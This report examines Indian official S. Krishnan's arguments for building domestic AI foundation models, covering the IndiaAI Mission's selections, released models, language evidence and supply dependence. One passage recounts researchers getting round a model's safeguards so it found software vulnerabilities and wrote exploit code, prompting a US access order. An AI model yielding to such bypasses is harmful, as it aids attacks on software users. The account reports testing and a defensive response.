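# S. Krishnan's case for India building its own foundation models

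## Krishnan's role and India's decision to fund its own models

S. Krishnan, the senior civil servant at India's Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology (MeitY), publicly argues that India should develop some of its own artificial intelligence models as well as use foreign ones. He reasons that existing models represent Indian languages and culture poorly, that India should not depend too heavily on any one country for the technology, and that it can build what it needs at modest cost. In 2025, his ministry selected the first Indian companies to develop models with state support.

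Krishnan joined the Indian Administrative Service, the permanent corps that supplies most of India's top officials, in 1989. His previous post was additional chief secretary for industries, investment promotion and commerce in the southern state of Tamil Nadu. These details come from CSIS's *Previewing India's AI Impact Summit with MeitY Secretary S. Krishnan* (2025), the transcript of his conversation with the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, on 8 December 2025. He was still Secretary on 4 December 2026, when IANS's *India must move early on physical AI, robotics to build deep-tech edge* (2026) reported his call for Indian firms to develop robotics products at home rather than contribute to innovations led elsewhere, which is much the same argument he makes for foundation models.

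A Secretary in the Indian government runs a ministry's administration and advises its minister. The minister, a politician, has the final say on policy and answers for it in Parliament. MeitY's minister is Ashwini Vaishnaw, and the public record of the model programme fits this division. Vaishnaw announced the chosen developers and reported the totals to Parliament, while Krishnan explained the reasoning, described the vetting of proposals and presided at several launches. The record doesn't show how much of the policy was Krishnan's own idea. He told CSIS that the prime minister's office and the Cabinet office oversee the ministry's work on AI, and that the ministry sees itself "primarily as a promoter" of the sector, though it also regulates and spends. He is therefore defending a policy he administers when he argues for Indian models, and his account of its history needs checking against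 the dates.

### What building a model means

A foundation model is a large AI system trained on a very broad collection of data and adaptable to many tasks. Sachdeva's review of the Indian programme, *From Proposals to Products*, defines the term in almost the same way. Developers usually state a model's size as its number of parameters, the values that training adjusts and that store what the model learns. A large language model (LLM) is a foundation model that works mainly with text. A small language model (SLM) is a cheaper language model, often built for a single sector such as health or law.

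A developer can train a model from scratch, producing every parameter in its own training run, or adapt a model that somebody else has trained. Adapting, or fine-tuning, means training the existing model further on new data, such as a collection of Tamil court judgments, so that it does better in that language or task. Adapting is far cheaper, but the new model keeps whatever the first developer put in. It also requires access to the original parameters, which is why open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download and run, matter so much in this debate. Krishnan and the Indian press usually call such models open source, which is a little generous because the developer can still keep the training data private.

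### From open models to a state programme

The government approved the IndiaAI Mission, its main AI programme, in March 2024, with a budget of ₹10,372 crore over five years (a crore is ten million; Krishnan puts the sum at about $1.25 billion). Funding Indian foundation models was not its first priority. In an interview at the India AI Impact Summit in February 2026, which appeared in NDTV's *No More Borrowed AI, India Needs Independent Models With "Kill Switch"*, Krishnan recalled that many people had proposed that India leave model-building to others, use open models and concentrate on applications. "That was fairly sound advice," he said. Discussions with experts in India and abroad then led the ministry to conclude that India needed its own capacity in some areas.

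Krishnan linked this debate to the Mission's timing in *MeitY Secretary S Krishnan*, an interview with Choudhury and Tripathi for the magazine Outlook Business. He said the early thinking shaped the Mission, and that the part dealing with models "was intentionally launched later". The interview is undated, but it probably took place before the first launches of February 2026, because Krishnan says he expects an Indian foundation model "in the near future".

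The dates are consistent with Krishnan's account. IndiaAI, the division of MeitY that runs the Mission, opened its call for model proposals on 30 January 2025, more than ten months after the Mission was approved. The only evidence that the delay was deliberate is Krishnan's word. DeepSeek may also have influenced the decision. In those same weeks, the Chinese company startled the industry with a capable model built at low cost, and high cost had been the sceptics' main objection. Krishnan credits consultation for the change, but both could have contributed.

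He also says that a consensus formed, but this is too strong because Nandan Nilekani, co-founder of the IT company Infosys, publicly opposed the idea.

Shortly before Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, was due in Delhi on 5 February 2025, DNA India quoted Krishnan as saying, "Our models will have to be built on open-source foundations." This fits with training from scratch if he meant published software and methods, which almost every developer reuses, but not if he meant published parameters, because a model that starts from another developer's parameters is by definition an adapted one. The DNA India report uses the phrase "open-source frameworks", which favours the first reading. Krishnan's example favours the second, because he cited DeepSeek as a hybrid approach, in which a developer integrates parts of an existing model and builds on them. He acknowledged that nobody could be sure what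 data the original models had learned from.

The example is probably the better guide to what he meant. If so, his remark is in line with the older advice. The remark did not contradict the call, because IndiaAI describes the models it wanted as "trained on Indian datasets", and an adapted model could also meet that condition. The commitment to training from scratch became explicit only in April, with the first selection. Krishnan's later position allows for both methods. He told Choudhury and Tripathi that using open-source models is essential and that India also needs its own foundation model.

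### The selections of 2025

By early March 2025 the ministry had received 67 proposals. Krishnan discussed them at Startup Mahakumbh, a trade fair for start-ups, before the first selection on 26 April. He said expert panels had reviewed the proposals and 47 concerned "reference models and LLM training", according to Outlook Business' undated report *MeitY In Final Stages To Select LLMs For Govt Aid*. On 6 March Vaishnaw had put the number for building LLMs at only 22, according to Outlook Business' *22 of 67 AI Project Proposals Under IndiaAI Mission For Building LLMs* (2025). Krishnan may have been using a wider category, but he did not explain what a reference model was. Proposals kept arriving until 30 April, and the total over three phases was 506.

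The government first chose Sarvam AI, a company that already made models for Indian languages. In *The government of India selects Sarvam* (26 April 2025), the company committed to building a model "from scratch" in three variants: a large one for advanced reasoning, a small one for real-time use and a compact one to run on personal devices. It would work with AI4Bharat, a research group at the Indian Institute of Technology (IIT) Madras.

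Sarvam gave no parameter count in that announcement, and official accounts differ. Vaishnaw spoke of 70 billion parameters at an event with Krishnan, according to Outlook Business' *Sarvam AI Will Build India's First Indigenous AI Foundational model*. A month later, the government's press office gave a figure of 120 billion in PIB's *India's Common Compute Capacity Crosses 34,000 GPUs* (2025). Sarvam eventually delivered two models, with 30 billion and 105 billion parameters.

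The same government release, of 30 May 2025, added three developers. Soket AI was to build an open-source 120-billion-parameter model suited to India's many languages and aimed at defence, healthcare and education. Gnani AI promised a 14-billion-parameter voice model that would process speech in several languages in real time. Gan AI planned a 70-billion-parameter text-to-speech model, with the stated aim of surpassing the world's best.

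Vaishnaw announced eight more builders in September. The most ambitious plan in Entrepreneur India's *India Expands AI Mission with 12 LLM Builders* (2025) came from BharatGen, a consortium led by IIT Bombay. It proposed to work up to a one-trillion-parameter model that handles text, speech and images. Fractal Analytics promised a reasoning model of up to 70 billion parameters, focused on science and medicine. Avataar AI promised a set of models for specific sectors, also of up to 70 billion parameters. ZenteiQ, whose name the press spells in several ways, planned a model for science and engineering.

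The other four plans were smaller or narrower. Tech Mahindra planned an 8-billion-parameter model for Hindi dialects and other Indian languages. Genloop planned three models with 2 billion parameters each, and Shodh AI planned a 7-billion-parameter model for discovering new materials. NeuroDX proposed a 20-billion-parameter model to analyse recordings of the brain's electrical activity for early signs of neurological disorders.

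These choices mark a turn towards specialised models, which Vaishnaw acknowledged. He said models that solve one sector's problems would be more useful and more in demand, Aryan reported in *Govt picks 8 more startups to build indigenous LLMs, sectoral SLMs*. Krishnan had similarly told the start-up fair in the spring that India's own model need not be a large language model. But he also told Choudhury and Tripathi that any foundation model developed in India must compete globally in technology, performance and price, which is harder to reconcile with this view. A model that reads brain recordings might well meet that condition because it has few rivals, whereas a general-purpose model has to compete with those of the largest laboratories in the world.

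### What the developers have released

The first launches came at the February 2026 summit, but accounts differ on the number of developers. Prime Minister Narendra Modi spoke of three Indian companies, according to NDTV. Tech Observer's *IndiaAI Mission launches four sovereign AI models for Indian languages* named four developers: Sarvam, BharatGen, Gnani and Soket. Including Soket looks premature, because the ministry did not unveil the company's foundation model until November.

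Krishnan launched the next one, Avataar's video generator Varya, on 12 June. He called it an answer to "all those people who say that model making" cannot succeed in India, according to The Pioneer's *India won't be second to anybody in developing AI models* (2026). Varya shows that an Indian company can build such a model. It is weaker evidence against the advice Krishnan had called sound, since the people who gave it could accept that India was able to build models and still doubt that this was the best use of its money.

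By July 2026, five models were out, two from Sarvam and one each from BharatGen, Gnani and Avataar. That month, Vaishnaw told Parliament that the government had identified 20 "sovereign" model proposals for support, 12 for LLMs and 8 for SLMs, as ANI's *IndiaAI Mission* (2026) reported. Some headlines mistakenly described the 20 proposals as 20 models. The proposals come from 12 developers, according to Business Standard's *Govt likely to push for use of domestic AI models* (2026).

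In November, the ministry also launched Soket's EKA-1, a model for mathematics, coding and reasoning, and ZenteiQ's Dhr 2B and Dhr 5B, which are small enough to run on a phone without an internet connection. According to webindia123's *MeitY unveils indigenous AI Models EKA-1, Dhr 2B and 5B* (2026), ZenteiQ trained both of its models from scratch, though on Google's cloud processors. That report counts three models, while IANS's *IndiaAI Mission releases 2 indigenous AI foundation models* (2026) counts two, presumably because IANS treats the Dhr pair as one.

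On 26 November Krishnan launched Chariot-1, which consists of a language model and a text-to-speech model, both trained from scratch in India. IANS's *Govt launches indigenous Chariot-1 AI foundation models under IndiaAI Mission* (2026) describes the developer, Chariot Artificial Intelligence, as one of the first four teams selected. The government's May 2025 announcement doesn't mention a company of that name. One of the four may have changed its name, most likely Gan AI, since it planned to work on text-to-speech, but this is a guess.

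The total by early December 2026 was at least ten if each size and component counts separately. It could be higher because Business Standard credits both Sarvam and BharatGen with several models. The same article lists Gnani, Gan AI, Fractal, Tech Mahindra and Shodh AI among the companies that still expect to release language models over the next 12 to 15 months.

| Developer | Plan announced in 2025 | Released by early December 2026 |
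|---|---|---|
| Sarvam AI | 70 or 120 billion parameters | 30 billion and 105 billion |
| Soket AI | 120 billion | EKA-1, 26 billion |
| Gnani AI | 14 billion, voice | A speech-to-speech model |
| BharatGen | Up to 1 trillion; text, speech and images | 17 billion, 22 Indian languages |
| Avataar AI | Sector models, up to 70 billion | Varya, 14 billion, video |
| ZenteiQ | Science and engineering model | Dhr, 2 billion and 5 billion |

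Most of the released models are much smaller than announced, and BharatGen's has less than a fiftieth of the parameters that the consortium named as its eventual goal. But size is a poor measure of quality. With a fixed amount of computing power, a developer can train a large model briefly or a smaller one for longer, and the smaller one will be cheaper to run. Soket seems to have chosen to train a smaller model for longer. It trained EKA-1 on 7.5 trillion tokens (the fragments of text that a model processes), or nearly 290 per parameter, which is a high ratio. The drop from 120 billion parameters to 26 billion may therefore reflect a sensible change of design or, equally, a shortage of processors, and the published figures are not enough to tell which.

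## The argument from Indian languages and culture

Krishnan's first reason for building Indian models is that existing ones represent India poorly. In February 2026 he told NDTV that they don't necessarily reflect all the data available in India's languages, and that he wanted models "sensitive to linguistic and cultural concerns in India". To CSIS he described an unbiased model as one trained on adequate Indian data. In Outlook Business' *MeitY Secretary S Krishnan Interview*, he gave the "inherent biases" of models trained on Western data as a reason not to rely on open-source ones. Together, these remarks make an argument in four steps:

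1. The internet holds little text in Indian languages compared with English.
2. Models trained mainly on English and Western data therefore serve Indian users worse, and carry bias.
3. India needs models trained on enough Indian data.
4. So India should build some models itself.

The last step follows only if nobody else will train on Indian data, or if adapting an existing model would not be good enough.

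Foreign developers accept the first step of the argument. *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026), the technical report on two models from the American chip company Nvidia, describes natural text as scarce in many Indian languages and uneven across scripts and subjects. But the shortage affects Indian developers too. Krishnan told CSIS that India generates a lot of data but has difficulty making enough of it available in usable form. The shortage shows in the training data for the BharatGen consortium's 17-billion-parameter model. *Param-2-17B*, BharatGen's description of the model, lists about 22 trillion tokens, of which 11 trillion were English text and only 3.5 trillion, or 16%, were in Hindi and other Indian languages. Much of the rest was code and mathematics.

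### Fluency, local knowledge and bias

Krishnan treats three complaints as one. A model may write ungrammatical or stilted Gujarati. It may write good Gujarati but have little information about Indian law, prices or public services. Or it may be biased, favouring one group's values or political assumptions over another's. A model can have any one of these faults without the others, and they don't all have the same remedy.

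*Samiksha* (Bhat, Hamna and colleagues), a study by Microsoft Research India, the data-collection platform Karya and the Collective Intelligence Project, gives examples of the first two. One Gujarati answer translated "work–life balance" and "stepping stone" word for word, which sounded unnatural to native speakers. When a Bengali speaker asked about paying an electricity bill online, the model recommended bKash, Nagad and Rocket, which are payment services in Bangladesh. This was a failure of local knowledge, though the researchers point out that nobody had told the model which country the user was in.

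*Sarvam-M*, Sarvam AI's account of a model it released in May 2025, describes bias that the company found while preparing training data. Sarvam screened answers generated by other models and flagged about 0.5% of them for slant on politics, nationality, race and similar subjects. In one published example, a model asked about American congressional elections answered with the Chinese government's position on non-interference in other countries' affairs. Krishnan's complaint about Western data is too narrow, because Indian developers also use Chinese models.

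### How thin data harms a model

A language model learns by predicting the next token in its training text and adjusting its parameters when it is wrong. Words, idioms and facts that rarely appear produce few adjustments, so the model remains unreliable on them. But some ability carries over between languages; for example, a model that has learned arithmetic from English text can often do sums in Hindi.

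Sarvam's tests of Mistral Small, a 24-billion-parameter model from the French company Mistral, show how much worse a model can perform in Indian languages than in English. The model solved 92% of a set of school mathematics problems in English, 82% after Sarvam had translated them into Indian languages, and only 44% when the translations were in Latin letters, which many Indians use for everyday messages. Clumsy translation may explain part of the drop.

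What a model learns from one Indian language can also help it with another. Ganesh Ramakrishnan, who leads BharatGen, argues in NDTV's *How BharatGen Is Building India's Sovereign AI Future* that these languages share sounds, vocabulary and grammar, and that most put subject, object and verb in the same order. His team therefore treats them as connected, so that a language with little text can benefit from related languages that have more.

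### Tokenization

Scarce data also makes a model more expensive to use. Before a model processes a text, a program called a tokenizer divides it into tokens from a fixed vocabulary, which developers compile from sample text. Common strings of letters get their own tokens. The tokenizer breaks rare strings into fragments or, in the worst case, into single bytes, the small units in which computers store text.

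*AI models for India*, a column by Ravindran and Narayanan for IIT Madras's magazine, uses the sentence "The cat sat on the mat", which splits into six tokens, one per word. A Hindi version, बिल्ली चटाई पर बैठी, has four words. But in the standard encoding, each character of the Hindi script takes three bytes and each English letter takes one, so the Hindi sentence takes 51 bytes and the English one 22. A tokenizer with all four Hindi words in its vocabulary would produce about four tokens, and one with no Hindi script in its vocabulary would produce 51, one per byte. Real tokenizers fall somewhere between the two.

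A model does a roughly fixed amount of computing for each token, and suppliers usually charge by the token. If one language takes three times as many tokens per word as another, an answer of the same length costs about three times as much and takes longer to arrive. It also uses more of the context window, the maximum amount of text a model can handle at once. BharatGen's model has a window of 4,096 tokens, which holds about 4,000 words at one token per word but only about 1,000 at four tokens per word.

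Sarvam AI's *Open-Sourcing Sarvam 30B and 105B* suggests how much a better tokenizer saves. Faster software let the company's smaller model produce three to six times as much text as a version of the Chinese model Qwen3 on Nvidia's H100 processor. Including the tokenizer's effect, Sarvam puts the advantage at up to ten times for Indian languages. Sarvam's wording is loose, but if ten is the total, the tokenizer contributes a factor of between 1.7 and 3.3. Sarvam reports the largest savings in tokens for languages with little digital text, such as Odia, Santali and Manipuri.

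Where a tokenizer splits a word matters as well as how many pieces it produces. Ravindran and Narayanan note that the Tamil word for "book" changes its ending according to its role in the sentence, so a tokenizer that separates or drops the ending can obscure who did what.

### How foreign models perform

*Samiksha* is the most informative test of the second step because its questions were not translated from English. Bhat and colleagues first asked 14 civil society organisations what people in India want to know about health, law, education and money. Paid native speakers then wrote 23,785 questions in ten Indian languages and Indian English. The researchers gave the questions to 17 models and had native speakers judge the answers from 14 of those models in two ways.

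In one exercise, the judges scored single answers from 1 to 3 on content, language, trustworthiness and local knowledge. The Chinese model Qwen3-235B came first with an average of 2.68, and OpenAI's GPT-5 came last, 0.25 points lower. In the other, the judges chose the better of two answers shown side by side. Google's Gemma 3 came first and GPT-5 second.

GPT-5's two results probably look inconsistent because of how the answers were scored. Its answers were long and full of jargon, which judges could mark down when they saw one answer alone, but a long answer can still beat a less detailed one in a comparison. The gap on the three-point scale is also small.

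These results only partly support Krishnan. The average score was slightly higher in Hindi (2.65) than in Indian English (2.61), so there is no sign that the models served Hindi speakers worse. Scores were lower in Gujarati, Punjabi and Marathi, and in Assamese the best and worst models were 0.73 points apart. Of the four qualities, the models differed most in local knowledge. They also have much room to improve. In the side-by-side test, judges called both answers bad in 23.8% of comparisons, and in 39.3% of those in Tamil, but called both good in only 0.6%.

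Microsoft sells AI services, including OpenAI's models, so its researchers have a stake in the results, although they published an unflattering one for GPT-5. The larger limitation is that the models tested date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may do better.

The evidence on speech favours Krishnan more clearly. Josh Talks, an Indian media company, and AI4Bharat, the research group at IIT Madras, built a benchmark called Voice of India to test how accurately systems transcribe Indian speakers. Josh Talks (2026) says the sample covers 15 languages and more than 1,200 districts, and that the scoring accepts legitimate spelling variations. According to NCN's *Global Speech AI Struggles to Understand India*, the test used about 35,000 speakers, and systems from OpenAI and Microsoft struggled to recognise how Indians actually speak.

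On 4 August 2026 the two organisations extended the name to a wider evaluation platform. Rediff's *Voice Of India Platform To Assess AI Systems For Indian Contexts* (2026) says the platform will assess language models, documents in Indian scripts, safety, cultural appropriateness and Indian legal reasoning, among other things. Krishnan spoke at the launch, but his remarks as reported in Rediff's *Why India Needs Strategic Autonomy In AI Ecosystem* (2026) were mainly about dependence and regulation.

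The platform could provide the outside checks that his argument needs, since it aims to cover dialects and cultural fit as well as grammar. The organisers call it independent, but AI4Bharat was announced as Sarvam's partner in building its state-backed model. The platform's rankings of Sarvam will be more convincing if other groups can reproduce them. AI4Bharat also runs *Indic LLM-Arena*, where the public can compare models' answers, and has promised a leaderboard once it has enough votes.

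### What the Indian models achieve

Sarvam trained its 30-billion-parameter model from scratch on 16 trillion tokens and its 105-billion-parameter model on 12 trillion, with a substantial share for the ten most widely spoken Indian languages. To test the models, it wrote 110 prompts in English, 50 for general conversation and 20 each for science, mathematics and coding. It translated these into 22 Indian languages, in both native and Latin script, for a total of 4,840 versions. Google's Gemini 3 compared the answers with those of rival models for fluency, correct script, usefulness and length. The larger Sarvam model won 90% of comparisons on average, and the smaller one 89%.

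These high figures are evidence of fluency more than of local knowledge, because every prompt began in English. Sarvam also designed the test and relied on an automated judge, and Bhat and colleagues found that such judges often disagree with native speakers. The choice of judge is also a problem for Krishnan's second step. The win rates mean little unless Gemini 3 can reliably assess fluency in 22 Indian languages, but if it can, at least one foreign model must know those languages rather well.

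BharatGen's model is a mixture of experts, so it uses only 2.4 billion of its 17 billion parameters for any given token. When asked in February how it compared with ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, Krishnan told NDTV that its results on the benchmarks BharatGen had published were "comparable with the best in the business".

He named no benchmark or score. BharatGen's *Param2-17B-Thinking* (2026), the model's entry in the government's repository, describes the design but lists no test results. BharatGen also develops benchmarks, including BhashaBench-V1, so the favourable comparison may rest on its own tests.

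The remark could be true of particular tasks in Indian languages, but it is hard to believe as a general comparison. BharatGen itself calls the release an early checkpoint, and its context window is tiny compared with the 128,000 tokens that Business Today's *Sarvam AI launches 30B and 105B open source models* (2026) gives for Sarvam's larger model. *Samiksha* does not settle the matter, because it included only an earlier BharatGen model with 2.9 billion parameters, which the researchers left out of the human judging after finding inconsistencies in its Hindi.

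### Does India have to build?

Sarvam supplied the best evidence against the fourth step. A month after the government selected it to train a model from scratch, the company released Sarvam-M. The M stands for Mistral, according to Sarvam's own page. Sarvam took Mistral Small and trained it further on 3.7 million prompts, about a third of them converted into ten Indian languages. Half of the converted prompts were in native script, a quarter in Latin letters and a quarter in the mixture of English and Indian languages that many people speak. Sarvam then used reinforcement learning, which rewards correct answers, on mathematics, coding, translation and following instructions.

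The company reports an average improvement of 20% over the base model on Indian-language benchmarks. This is a relative figure, and the underlying scores show where the gains came from:

| Test | Mistral Small | Sarvam-M |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge, Indian scripts | 64% | 79% |
| General knowledge, Latin letters | 49% | 66% |
| School mathematics, Indian scripts | 82% | 92% |
| School mathematics, Latin letters | 44% | 82% |
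| MILU, Indian-language questions | 59% | 75% |
| General knowledge, English | 88% | 87% |

These gains are large for a model that Sarvam did not have to train from scratch, and performance in English barely fell. But they probably overstate how much the model's command of Indian languages improved. Sarvam-M reasoned step by step before answering, an ability that Sarvam had added and that helps with mathematics in any language. Sarvam had also used its own translation software to produce both training prompts and several of the tests, so the model had been trained on similar wording.

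Native speakers ranked Sarvam-M lower than Sarvam's own automated test did. In the company's test of everyday conversation, an automated scorer gave Sarvam-M an average of 8.12 out of 9, compared with 7.40 for Gemma 3. But Sarvam had used the same scorer to choose which model would write Sarvam-M's training answers, so Sarvam-M had in effect been trained to write answers that the scorer rated highly. When Bhat and colleagues asked native speakers to choose between answers, Gemma 3 came first and Sarvam-M was not among the top three.

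Sarvam-M's public reception is harder to measure. Its entry in the government repository, Sarvam AI's *sarvamM* (2025), showed 76 downloads, but few people seem to get models there. BharatGen's 17-billion-parameter model, for example, has 94 downloads there and about 37,600 on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models. Sarvam AI has since withdrawn Sarvam-M from its paid service.

Defenders of training from scratch reply that an adapted model keeps the base model's tokenizer and whatever its first developer taught it. Sarvam's failed experiments support the point about tokenizers. When the company added Indian-language tokens to Mistral Small's vocabulary, the model lost much of its knowledge, and extensive further training did not restore it. Replacing the vocabulary with another model's worked no better than ordinary fine-tuning. Sarvam concluded that it needed to train models from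 scratch with efficient tokenizers.

That conclusion is too strong, because a developer can also choose a better base model. Google DeepMind's *Sarvam AI built a translation model with Gemma 3* includes a chart in which Gemma 3 needs fewer tokens per word than Llama 3.1 or Mistral Small 3.1, averaged over English and several Indian languages. Sarvam built its translation model for 22 Indian languages on Gemma 3. Google has an obvious interest in publicising this, but Sarvam chose the model.

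The inherited training data is a more serious problem, at least for bias. A developer that adapts a model can correct the bias it notices, as Sarvam did, but cannot inspect the text that caused the bias. Ramakrishnan says that people who don't know where a model's data came from don't really control it. Gaps in factual knowledge are easier to fill. When Sarvam let its model look things up in Wikipedia, correct answers on a test of obscure facts rose from 5% to 72% in English, and reached 59% in Indian languages. Lookup works only for facts that somebody has written down, and an encyclopedia will rarely list the services of a village health centre.

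Foreign companies can also train on Indian data, and Nvidia has done so. It used a Google model to translate English documents into 22 Indian languages and produced about 2.8 trillion tokens, roughly four-fifths of the Indian-language text in BharatGen's training mix. Nvidia used this text to train an existing model further and says other developers can use it too.

Text translated from English may make a model more fluent in Indian languages, but it adds little about India that English writers had not already recorded. Ravindran and Narayanan also warn that models trained on poor translations will sound unnatural to native speakers. Original Indian text and speech would help more, whether the model is adapted from an existing one or trained from scratch. Krishnan's argument from language therefore supports collecting and publishing Indian data more strongly than training every model in India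 from scratch.

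## The argument from dependence on foreign suppliers

Krishnan's second argument is that a foreign model belongs to somebody else, who could withdraw it. More Indian training data would not remove that risk, even if the model wrote perfect Tamil. Asked whether India should just build applications on open-source models, he told Outlook Business that nobody could guarantee the models "will remain available in the future". In February 2026 he warned NDTV of a situation in which "somebody else holds the kill switch", and said that India should fully control its data, with Indian entities deciding how it is used. He also told Choudhury and Tripathi that India should not become "overly dependent on models from a single country".

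These risks involve different losses, some sudden and some slow:

| What India could lose | How | When it would hurt | What would help |
|---|---|---|---|
| A hosted model, which runs on the supplier's computers | The supplier or its government blocks access | At once | A supplier in another country, or a model running in India |
| New open-weight models | Developers stop publishing them | Over months or years | The ability to train models at home |
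| Foreign cloud capacity | The provider closes accounts | At once | Data centres under Indian control |
| New AI processors | A government refuses export licences | Over years | Chips from several countries, or made in India |

Only the first two rows concern models. Training a model in India does nothing by itself about the other two.

### If open models stop coming

A developer cannot recall weights that others have already downloaded. It can only stop publishing new ones or attach a stricter licence to them. If every foreign developer stopped publishing new weights tomorrow, Indian companies could keep using and further training the models they have, but without later versions they would fall further behind the best systems each year.

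Amit Shukla, a joint secretary who works on cyber diplomacy at India's foreign ministry, expects open-source development to "plateau very soon", according to ThePrint's *Indian AI firms staring at a structural trap* (2026). Speaking in a personal capacity at a Delhi conference in May 2026, he said it makes no sense to spend billions of dollars on models and then release them openly. He thought paid access to closed models was no safer, because they run on foreign clouds and anybody could "feel very upset about you and switch it off".

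Krishnan's economic reasoning leaves out companies that profit from giving models away. Nvidia publishes models and sells the processors that people need to run them, and a developer behind the market leaders may publish its models to win users. But a company can stop publishing models when doing so is no longer profitable, so he is right that there is no guarantee they will remain available.

An Indian model might not fill the gap. If open releases stopped, a model trained in India would be an improvement only once it surpassed the last foreign one that Indian companies had downloaded. The better reason to train from scratch now is to gain experience. A country that had never trained large models could not start as soon as its supply ended, because the work takes experienced engineers, prepared data and thousands of processors. Krishnan told Choudhury and Tripathi that "long-term resilience"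 was a reason for an Indian model. Gaining experience fits that reason, and it doesn't require the first models to be the best available.

### The American order of June 2026

On 9 June 2026 the American company Anthropic released two versions of its newest model. Claude Fable 5 was for general use, while Claude Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went to a small group of partners working on cyber defence. Three days later the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend access for all foreign nationals, wherever they were, including the company's own employees. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the government's letter gave no details of the security concern. Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality, so it disabled both models for everyone, including Americans. Its other models stayed available.

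Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) traces the order, which had nothing to do with India, to a report in which Amazon researchers got round Fable 5's safeguards and had the model identify software vulnerabilities. In one case it also wrote code showing how to exploit a flaw. Anthropic found that several less capable models could do the same, but still trained a new filter to block the technique. The government lifted the controls on 30 June and access returned the next day, 19 days after the order. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) called the order unprecedented, though Sobhan's *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (2026) reported that Washington also asked OpenAI to limit its GPT-5.6 model to vetted partners.

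The order came a day after Tata Consultancy Services (TCS), India's largest IT services company, announced that it would train 50,000 employees on Claude. Infosys and HCLTech had made similar partnerships with American AI companies. Analysts who spoke to Business Today (2026) expected no immediate disruption, because most of the work was at an early stage and the large firms used several suppliers. One analyst worried, though, that multinational clients might no longer be able to run the same model in all their offices. HCLTech already had another hedge, as it was investing $150 million in Sarvam for a stake of about 10%.

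Krishnan raised the matter on 25 June in Washington, where he was attending a summit of Pax Silica, a US-led coalition on technology supply chains. Both models were still unavailable to Indian users. "We can't have abrupt cutoffs," he said, according to ANI's *India Seeks US Assurance on AI Tech Access Reliability* (2026), and he reported an American understanding that "for trusted partners, access will not be an issue". Deccan Chronicle's *US Assures India AI Access Won't Be Cut Off* reported a stronger assurance, that the US would not cut off access once it had provided it. The assurance is weaker in Krishnan's own words, because the US would decide who is trusted.

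India already had some claim to that status. In January, Krishnan described the invitation to join Pax Silica as recognition of India as a trusted partner, according to Lokmat Times' *India's inclusion in Pax Silica reflects strategic trust* (2026). India joined in February, but the June order still applied to Indians.

The episode proves Krishnan's basic point, because a foreign government did hold a kill switch and used it without warning over a problem India had not caused. The episode is weaker evidence that India should build its own models. No Indian model could have replaced Fable 5. A second supplier was enough for a cutoff this short and narrow, since users who could manage with a less capable model still had Anthropic's older models and those of its competitors.

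A longer order covering every American model would be a harder test. Of the three model developers that Business Today lists as partners of TCS, only the French company Mistral is outside the United States. Krishnan's warning about depending on a single country is therefore more useful than his remark about the kill switch, because buyers can use it to decide what kind of second supplier to look for. A domestic model would be most valuable in public services that cannot stop and can run on a modest system, such as answering routine questions about benefits.

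Suppliers can also deny India a new model without cutting off the ones it already uses. In April 2026 Anthropic limited an earlier model, Claude Mythos Preview, to about forty organisations because of its hacking ability. Bhandari (2026) notes in *Build, Not Buy*, an article for the think tank Carnegie India, that none was Indian. Bhandari thinks India might have earned early access if it had the institutions to test such models and the security to protect them. Training its own language model would not have given India either of these.

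### Data and the "digital colony"

An Indian who uses a hosted foreign model may be sending data to computers abroad, where another country's law applies. The problem is older than AI. Sandeep Shukla, who directs the International Institute of Information Technology in Hyderabad, spoke at the same conference as Amit Shukla and cited an estimate that 60 to 70% of Indian government data runs on international servers.

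Vivek Raghavan, co-founder of Sarvam, compares this dependence to colonial trade. He told the Bengaluru Tech Summit in November 2026 that India once exported cotton and imported cloth, and that now "we are exporting data and importing intelligence". He warned that the country could become a "digital colony", according to Business Standard's *Foreign AI models can turn India into a digital colony* (2026). His warning rests partly on the claim that foreign companies train their models on Indian users' queries, but whether they do so depends on each supplier's terms.

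Raghavan's company, Sarvam, sells a remedy for the risk he warns about. On the day of that report, it opened Token Factory, a service that offers both Sarvam's models and foreign ones. Sarvam promotes it as an Indian alternative for running models on processors in India. This is a good reason to treat his warning with caution, but the service also suggests a cheaper way to address it. If an Indian company runs a foreign open-weight model on its own processors in India, users' queries don't have to leave the country. Indian hosting can therefore meet Krishnan's demand for control over data, whoever trained the model.

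### Imported processors

Even a model hosted in India runs on imported processors. Indian developers have mostly trained their models on Nvidia's chips, though ZenteiQ used Google's. Business Today's *India’s AI dream runs on a stack it does not control* (2026) also lists software frameworks as a foreign dependency. Sandeep Shukla says control is impossible without the "actual ability to produce the compute stack yourself".

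That goes too far, because chips, like downloaded weights, keep working after the supplier stops selling them. A model that runs on Indian-owned processors in India could survive an export ban for years, whereas access to Fable 5 ended in one evening. But the chips would age, and India could not easily buy the larger number it would need to train better models. Domestic models therefore delay the harm from a cutoff, which has some value, but they do not end India's dependence on foreign suppliers.

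The United States has shown that it is willing to ration chips. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued a framework that limited how many advanced processors most countries could import. It exempted only eighteen countries, and India was not among them. The Trump administration withdrew the framework, but Bhandari points out that, according to a US government watchdog, the withdrawal cannot formally take effect until it goes to Congress. An expert told Hindustan Times that Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Indonesia faced new American curbs in November 2026 because they had served as transshipment routes (*US curbs open up to scrutiny key pathway Chinese AI labs use*, 2026).

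India's position has improved since the 2025 framework. ISAS, a research institute at the National University of Singapore, describes closer cooperation with the United States under Trump and an American plan to help with India's shortage of computing power. This cooperation makes a cutoff less likely, but it also increases India's dependence on foreign suppliers.

Krishnan's answer is to diversify. After the Washington summit he said there was broad recognition that no country could build the entire AI ecosystem alone, and that countries would work on "a diversified and resilient supply chain" from energy and semiconductors to models and applications. This would help if a factory closed or a company raised its prices, but it would do less against an American export order. Ashok Chandak, who heads India's semiconductor industry association, named Nvidia, AMD and Intel as the companies that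 dominate AI computing. All three are American, so even if India bought from all of them, the US government could still stop every delivery.

Bhandari wants India to make part of the hardware itself. The IndiaAI Mission set aside about ₹4,568 crore for computing and had assembled around 38,000 processors by late 2025, well above its first target of 10,000. But he argues that "compute purchased is not the same as capability built", and most of the government's recent AI policy papers treat computing power as something to procure.

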